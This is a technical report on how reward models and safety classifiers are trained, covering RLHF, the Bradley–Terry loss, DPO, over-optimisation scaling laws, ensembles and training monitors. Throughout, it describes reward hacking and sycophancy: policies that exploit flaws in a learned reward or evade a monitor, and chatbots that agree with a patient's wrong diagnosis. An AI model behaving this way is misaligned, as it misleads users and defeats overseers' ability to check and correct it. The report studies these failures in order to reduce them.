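# How reward models and safety classifiers are trained, and what each method costs in interpretability, verifiability and robustness

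## Reward models, safety classifiers and the three properties compared

Reward models and safety classifiers are programs that evaluate the output of another AI system. A reward model gives an output a score, and developers train the system to raise that score. A safety classifier estimates whether a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange is harmful, so that an operator can flag or block it. This report calls both "overseers". It calls the system they evaluate the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which for a chatbot are the words it produces.

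Most reward models and safety classifiers are neural networks trained on examples, and they make mistakes. A policy trained against a faulty reward model learns its faults. How far people can trust either kind of model depends on whether they can tell what it responds to (interpretability), whether they can check that its verdicts or construction are correct (verifiability), and whether it keeps working under optimization pressure or attack (robustness).

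Developers train overseers because people cannot grade everything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Such agents learn by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would be "prohibitively expensive". Instead, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which most people can recognise but could not demonstrate to a robot or write as a formula.

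### Where overseers act

The same recipe, applied to language models, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with a team of 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
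2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer.
3. The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

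In the third step no person is looking. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a video game the rules fix the score. Here the developers have to learn the scoring function from data, and they may learn it wrongly. The usual training objective therefore contains a brake, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write in this form:

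$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a finite sample of answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the policy drifts further from that sample as it trains, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

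Reward models are also used to select training data and to rank several candidate answers at inference time, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

Safety classifiers usually run in a finished product, where one may read the user's prompt before the policy answers and another may read the answer before the user sees it. Developers can also use a classifier during training to penalise or discard outputs, in which case it is called a monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests two kinds of monitor on policies whose training environment contains a deliberate loophole. One is a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input, and the other is a judge, a language model that evaluates an output by generating text. The probe gives a score from 0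 to 1 and the judge a score from 0 to 10. The experimenters converted each score to a yes or no using a threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. When such a verdict feeds into the reward, there is little difference between a classifier and a reward model, because the policy can earn more reward by evading the monitor.

### A patient with the wrong diagnosis

Suppose a patient describes her symptoms to a chatbot and says she is sure she has a particular disease, but she is wrong. In answer A, the chatbot agrees with her warmly and confidently. In answer B, it says that a different condition fits her symptoms better, explains why, and says how unsure it is. A good overseer should rank B above A.

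In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient pressed one belief for three turns without offering new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a close rival of the right one. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 10.7% and 15.7% of the close cases. Half the time, Gemma-3-27B accepted a disease that the researchers had made up.

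Overseers seem partly responsible for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that preference models reward it. A contractor without medical training, for example, may well prefer an assured, friendly answer to one that contradicts the patient and then hedges.

### What a training method consists of

"Training method" covers several choices that developers can make separately: where the labels come from, what objective the overseer trains on, and what it outputs.

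Labels can come from human comparisons, another AI model, written rules or the result of running a program. Wang and colleagues argue that each source loses part of what the developers wanted. A single score combines human preferences on many matters, and it may reflect a confident tone or tidy formatting better than it reflects accuracy. An AI labeller's blind spots carry over into its labels. A program that compares the final diagnosis with a verified answer would mark A wrong every time, but it would not check whether B was honest about uncertainty. Developers also mix sources. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Bai and colleagues whose reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human ones.

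The training objective is a separate choice from the source of the labels. The most common objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, takes pairs of answers and raises the score of the preferred one above that of the rejected one. Others use single answers labelled correct or incorrect, or label each step of a chain of reasoning. Lambert points out that training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions still uses the ordinary preference objective, even though the labels come from a correctness check. A model trained on pairs learns only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so a score of 2 means little by itself. This matters for a classifier that has to decide whether to block a message, because it needs a scale with a fixed cut-off.

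Then there is the form of the output, which does most to decide what a person can read:

| Form of the output | What a person would see for answer A |
|---|---|
| A single number | A score, and no reason for it |
| Text with a verdict (a judge) | A paragraph of assessment, then a grade |
| A list of criteria met (a rubric) | "Names the correct condition: no. States its uncertainty: no." |
| A reading of activations (a probe) | A probability computed from the policy's internal state |

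Pan and colleagues criticize the single number as opaque and credit judges with showing a rationale. They describe rule-based rewards as interpretable but typically sparse, so the policy seldom gets a signal from them.

A written criterion for the patient's case already exists. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that receives an answer already known to be wrong and must decide whether its medical substance matches the user's false claim, ignoring merely agreeable phrasing. Anyone can read and understand this criterion, but it is deliberately narrow. In a further 19.5% of cases in Manoranjan and colleagues' conversations, models dropped their leading diagnosis for a third disease that the patient had not proposed. Some of those switches may have corrected a bad first guess, but a reward based on this criterion alone would not penalize any of the others.

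### Proxy scores and gold scores

Checking whether training has helped requires an evaluator other than the overseer that trained the policy. The overseer's score is called the proxy score, and the gold score comes from a stronger evaluator that the developers kept out of training.

The usage goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgement would have been the natural gold standard, but they needed far more labels than they could pay for, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against the proxy models, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. It is called reward hacking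 when the gain in proxy score comes from exploiting flaws in the reward without doing what the developers intended.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their analysis, the amount of optimisation that preference data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

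The "gold" evaluator stands in for the true objective, but it can be wrong. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward, but nobody observes the true objective. The 6-billion-parameter gold model was a reward model from the InstructGPT work, so it had itself learned from contractors' rankings. If such a model tends to score confident doctors highly, it will give answer A a high score, the proxy that learned from it will do the same, and an experimenter comparing the two will find no problem.

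### Interpretability, verifiability and robustness

Interpretability can mean knowing why an overseer preferred answer A to answer B in one case, or knowing what it rewards across all the answers it might see. Progress on the first does not necessarily bring the second, and even the first is hard. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained explainer models to compare two answers and name specific behaviours that earned one of them the higher score. It tested each explanation by rewriting the answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time. The same explainers predicted which answer the reward model preferred with 82% to 92% accuracy, so an explainer can predict a preference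 well and still be wrong about its cause.

A judge that writes out its reasons raises the same worry. Its rationale is faithful only if it reports the considerations that produced the verdict, and a fluent rationale might not. *SAFER* (2025) makes this distinction for reward models, separating justifications in words from the internal features that affect the score. The standard methods for examining a model's internals need some adapting, because they were made for models that output words and a reward model outputs one number. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that rebuilds those methods around the weights that produce the number.

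Verifiability covers three questions of very different difficulty. The first is whether a particular verdict is right. Someone can check answer A against the verified diagnosis, but it is harder to settle whether B expressed the right amount of doubt. The second is whether the overseer as a whole has a stated property, such as never scoring agreement with a false diagnosis above a correction. A test on a thousand cases gives an estimate for similar cases, and anything firmer needs a statistical or formal guarantee. The third is whether the developer trained the overseer as claimed. A hospital that buys a classifier may want evidence that the vendor used the labels it advertises and that nobody added others, and good test results provide very little of that evidence.

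Robustness is always robustness against some optimisation pressure, and the pressure can come from three places. A policy in training applies it blindly, through an enormous number of attempts. Best-of-$n$ selection applies it without changing the policy at all: the system draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues express this too as a divergence from the starting policy,

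$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for a thousand samples and only about 10 for sixty thousand. Reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence for a similar effect, so they warn against comparing the two methods on this scale. The third source is a human adversary, who changes the prompts and learns from each refusal. Divergence has no obvious meaning there, and the usual measure is how often attempts succeed.

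Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human feedback throughout training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, but people had to be available the whole time to give it.

An overseer can have some of the three properties without the others, as the patient's case shows. The rule "add a point if the answer states some uncertainty" is easy to understand, a text search can confirm its verdicts, and it ranks B above A. But it also gives a point to answer C, which agrees with the patient's wrong diagnosis and adds that one can never be completely certain. A policy trained on this rule would probably soon learn to give answers like C. A scalar reward model that agrees with an experienced physician on 98 of 100 test pairs is accurate, but nobody can say why it prefers B. It may have learned something about diagnosis, or it may prefer B because B is longer,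 as corrections tend to be. The test set can't distinguish these explanations, so a preference for length would go unnoticed until a policy trained on that score started sending patients very long answers.

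## Scalar reward models trained on pairwise preferences

The standard reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model converts a text into a hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers, and its final matrix turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers remove this matrix and attach a single vector of weights, the linear head. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a dot product:

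$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together, and $u$ is the head. This last step is easy to follow because it is only a weighted sum, but the numbers that go into it have no stated meaning. Multi-attribute scores and extracted rubrics are attempts to supply that meaning, and reasoning judges replace the single number with a written assessment.

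### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one that the labeller preferred ($y^+$) and one that the labeller rejected ($y^-$). Developers connect scores to choices through a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

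The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

In the example of the patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis, suppose the reward model gives 2.1 to answer B, which corrects her, and 0.6 to answer A, which agrees with her. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer B 82% of the time. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose B and 1.70 if the labeller chose A. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

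Adding 10 to both scores would leave the gap at 1.5 and the loss unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because any term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, so B's 2.1 can't be compared with a 2.1 for an answer about tax law. Before comparing different reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each one's scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero. A constant per prompt doesn't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, because it raises the reward of every possible answer to that prompt equally.

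The 82% is trustworthy only if the model is calibrated, which depends on the labels. Human annotators usually agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 75% for even the clearest pair, a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gaps can grow without limit. Gao and colleagues had perfectly consistent labels, because their gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as preferred, and they rescaled the proxy scores afterwards to correct for this.

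Another problem with reading the gap as a measure of quality is that it doesn't show how much harm answer A would do. A gap of 1.5 means only that about 82 in 100 labellers would pick B.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Developers can also do without the head. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, they train the policy itself on the preference pairs, and the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. The derivation starts from the usual objective of reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises it has a known form,

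$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. The remaining term, $\beta\ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$, is the implicit reward. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. With $\beta$ set to 1, B leads A by 1.5 if training has made B about 4.5 times as probable and left A's probability unchanged.

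A model with a linear head is an explicit reward model. Earlier work had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit ones. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same base models on the same data with the same loss, so that only the formula for the score differed.

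Their explanation comes from following a single training step. Suppose the step uses the pair $(y^+, y^-)$, and look at what happens to the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the explicit score changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle.$$

A scalar reward model's score for a new answer $\bar y$ rises if the representation of $\bar y$ resembles that of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer gains along with it. The implicit score changes by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer. Each term's coefficient is positive if the two tokens match but can be negative if they differ, in which case similar meaning lowers the new answer's score. Training on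 "this is more likely to be X" could thus lower the implicit score of "X fits your symptoms better".

Razin and colleagues proved an extreme case for one-token answers. With fixed representations, the implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data, however long it trains, while the explicit model can rank those tokens correctly if the representations separate good ones from bad.

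They then tested it on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and marked the agreeing answers as preferred. Both kinds of reward model ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

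The difference was smaller on ordinary datasets. The next experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (mathematics). GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat answers and translated them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
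| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, though rewording lowered their scores too. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models scored ten points higher. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for that result to later work. Both kinds of model performed close to chance on chat and code when trained on mathematics.

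An implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. This counts against a rival explanation, which held that the implicit model has a harder task because raising a correct answer's score means raising its probability. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The explicit model ranked test pairs with an accuracy of 0.980 and the implicit model with 0.993, yet the implicit model did not generate a single correct cycle. This is possible because the score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, the score rises by $\beta \ln 10$, but the model will still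 almost never generate that route.

Unlike an explicit score, the implicit score can be broken down by token, which makes it easier for a person to inspect. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a developer can print how much each token of answer B added to its score. But this breakdown doesn't show why those tokens counted, and the rewording results are a reason to be wary of a score that depends so much on wording.

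### How far a policy can optimise before quality falls

Both kinds of reward model fail if a policy optimises against them for long enough, and the usual measure of "long enough" is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the answers that the policy now gives, of the same log ratio that defines the implicit reward:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

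The divergence is zero for an unchanged policy and $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, for a policy that has dropped half of its original answers (by probability) and doubled the probability of the rest.

In their 2022 experiments with a gold model in place of human labellers, Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They took the square root because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. For a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

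$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ selection and the second is for reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL weight $\beta$ in the training objective. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked it with 60,000 answers per prompt, so that result was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite.

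The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}d$, is zero at the peak, $d=\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Suppose the chatbot drafts 16 answers to the patient and sends the one with the highest score. The divergence is $\ln 16 - 15/16$, about 1.84 nats, so $d$ is about 1.35. With invented constants $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which takes about 148 drafts. Sixteen drafts capture 90% of the possible gain, while sixty thousand take far more compute and capture only 66%, because by then selection mostly favors answers that the proxy overrates.

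The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1}$ and takes longer to come down, returning to zero at $e$ times the peak distance.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two ways a proxy can go wrong. The first is noise, which they link to $\alpha$. If the proxy is the true score plus random error, choosing the highest proxy score partly selects for errors that happen to be positive, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy. Under their assumptions about the noise, this alone could never make the true score fall. The second is extrapolation, which they think is mostly responsible for $\beta$, and so for the fall in the true score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to reward length, and the policy would write longer and longer answers until the extra length no longer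 made them better.

Several findings about what moves the curves are useful in practice:

- Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, so their peaks were later and higher.
- Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not help, and four times as much data did.
- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
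- A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. If that is right, an ordinary test set gives some information about robustness, but it does not show where the gold score peaks. Without a gold evaluator, a developer sees only the proxy score. Meanwhile, the policy's answers can become wordy and confident without becoming more helpful, much like answer A, as Lambert describes in slides for his course on RLHF.

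Policies trained without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Adding a length correction to the objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

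Gao and colleagues caution that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the 2022 curves might not hold for policies that can.

### Ensembles

One reward model may have a flaw that another doesn't share. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, with different random starting weights in the head and a different order of examples, and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five models score answer A at 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.8, and answer B at 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The last model scores A so high because A triggers a flaw in that model.

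| How to combine the five scores | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lowest score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The mean picks A, because a single faulty model can drag it up. The other two rules pick B.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither conservative rule showed any over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. Averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to over-optimisation with the flipped labels. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

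The two conservative rules worked less well in reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which was then the standard algorithm for RLHF. Both reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The ensemble in the table above would fail if all five models had learned to reward a confident tone. All five would score A at about 2, so every rule would pick A. *Helping or herding? Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) states its finding in its title. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises that finding as the policy still exploiting misleading features when all the members agree on them. Models that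 share a base model and a dataset are likely to agree on quite a lot. Training them with different random seeds can reveal errors that arise by chance in training, but not a bias in the labels they all learn from.

Ensembles also use more memory and computation than a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from just one model.

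Ensembles do worse in recent comparisons than in the original one. Ono and colleagues compared the variance rule, using three smaller reward models to keep the total size similar, with a standard algorithm using one reward model. The figures below are the percentage of answers that a gold evaluator ranked above a human-written reference. SignCert-PO is Ono and colleagues' own method.

| Task and policy | Before RL | One reward model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
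|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than plain optimisation on all four summarisation runs and better on both instruction-following runs. In those two runs, plain optimisation left the policy worse than it had been before reinforcement learning, so there was over-optimisation to prevent. The instructions also come from AlpacaFarm, the benchmark that Coste and colleagues used. The smaller ensemble members could explain part of the difference, although larger ones did not help on the Pythia 1B summaries. Some of the ensemble figures come from a single run.

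*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports a similar result with a policy of half a billion parameters. The gold score improved by at most 1.00 with the variance rule and 0.94 with the mean, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. These are peak values, so they leave out any advantage a cautious method has from staying level after its peak. A developer without a gold evaluator would not know when to stop training with a less cautious method.

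### Retraining on the policy's new answers

If the trouble is that the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, the obvious remedy is to collect new data where the policy now is. Developers pause, have labellers compare fresh answers, train a new reward model and carry on. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they worked out what their curve predicts. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of $d/k$, assume the constants are the same in each round, and add up the gains:

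$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln k)$$

Retraining adds $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\ln k$. It does nothing about the noise in $\alpha$, because a new reward model makes new random errors.

The formula's predictions are very optimistic. Four rounds would move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high, and forty rounds would multiply both by forty. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some unknown number of rounds. The assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant also looks doubtful, because later answers may be harder to tell apart, and labellers who like a confident tone in the first round will probably still like it in the fourth.

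Later evidence is less encouraging than the formula. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Wolf and colleagues (2025) for the finding that such failures persist under iterated RLHF. We would expect this in the patient's case. New comparisons from the same contractors can correct a reward model that has extrapolated badly about length, since the contractors can see that an answer is too long, but those comparisons can't correct a model that has accurately learned the contractors' mistake about which diagnosis sounds right.

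### Making the update more cautious

Two methods from 2026 keep a single reward model and change how the policy uses its scores. Ono and colleagues start from the fact that algorithms of the GRPO type subtract the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the answer more probable, and if it is negative, less. A wrong sign therefore trains the policy in the wrong direction, which is worse than a wrong size. For each answer they calculate how far the head's weights would have to move to flip the sign:

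$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

$A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ the answer's hidden representation and $\bar h$ the group's average. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the amount of error to guard against. This multiplier is lowest for answers with a small positive advantage and a representation far from the average. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the first answer's representation is at distance 2 from the average, $\Delta_j$ is 0.15 and the answer keeps a third of its advantage. If the second's is at distance 6, $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so the update makes that answer less probable.

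It had the best result on five of the six tasks in the table. On the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B summaries, a method that discourages unfamiliar answers did best, with 78.3%. It added negligible computing time and helped most when the reward model had little preference data. The KL penalty was still necessary, because both it and plain optimisation collapsed when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold evaluator's verdicts, which a developer ordinarily could not do.

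In these runs, the reward model's rate of agreement with the gold evaluator on the policy's current answers fell towards 50% under plain optimisation as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. A buyer who sees only the accuracy on the original test pairs would not know that the reward model was close to chance on the policy's answers by the end of training.

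Answers with a larger $\Delta_j$ agreed with the gold evaluator more often, so the measure is somewhat informative about real errors. But it measures how sensitive a verdict is to small changes in the head. A preference for confident doctors that is present throughout the training data could easily survive those changes, in which case SignCert-PO would not correct it.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet handle uncertainty in the learned reward by considering every reward function close to it and minimising worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the policy's score and the score of the best policy under the same reward function. In practice, this becomes a small bonus for answers that have a high proxy score but that the policy seldom gives, and the bonus grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The peak gold improvement was 1.43, the highest in their comparison. The textbook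 method, which maximises the worst-case reward, had the lowest peak, at 0.79. In their analysis, its penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on any answer, whether the reward model ranks it first or last, and so discards ranking information that may be good.

They also prove that minimising regret does at least as well as the worst-case method if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly and gets only the sizes of the gaps between them wrong. That is a strong condition. The theorem doesn't apply to a reward model that ranks A above B, because that model has the order wrong.

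### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers who find that their reward model favours long answers usually add a penalty or retrain it on better data. They find out whether the change worked only after another training run, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the outcome before that run.

Take several answers from the current policy to the same prompt and score each with the old and the new reward model. Call the change in score $\Delta r$, and let $f_k$ be some feature of an answer, such as its length. To a first approximation, the average amount of that feature will change by

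$$\Delta s_k\approx\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k,\Delta r)\big],$$

where the covariance is across answers to one prompt and $\kappa$ reflects how far training goes. Suppose four answers to the patient have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the edit changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance is positive (20), so the policy will write longer answers, even if the edit was supposed to be about something else. Any constant that the new model adds to every answer for a prompt drops out here too.

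To test this, they edited copies of a reward model to reward headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less. They retrained a placebo copy in the same way without changing what it rewarded. They then ran 54 training runs of 200 steps, starting from six versions of a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and finalized every forecast before the first run. Two of the eight edits made answers so long that many hit the length limit, so they excluded those edits under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across the six versions, and it explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

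They compared the covariance with a more intuitive method, which deletes a feature from an answer and treats the drop in score as that feature's contribution. This method explained 50%, and almost all of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7% against 84% for the covariance. When the reward model scores headers more highly, long answers that contain headers also gain, and the deletion method misses this because it includes no estimate for length. The effects of deletions were also not additive. Removing headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing all three lowered it by 0.49.

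A developer could accurately measure how much a scalar reward model rewards each feature and still be wrong about what the policy will do.

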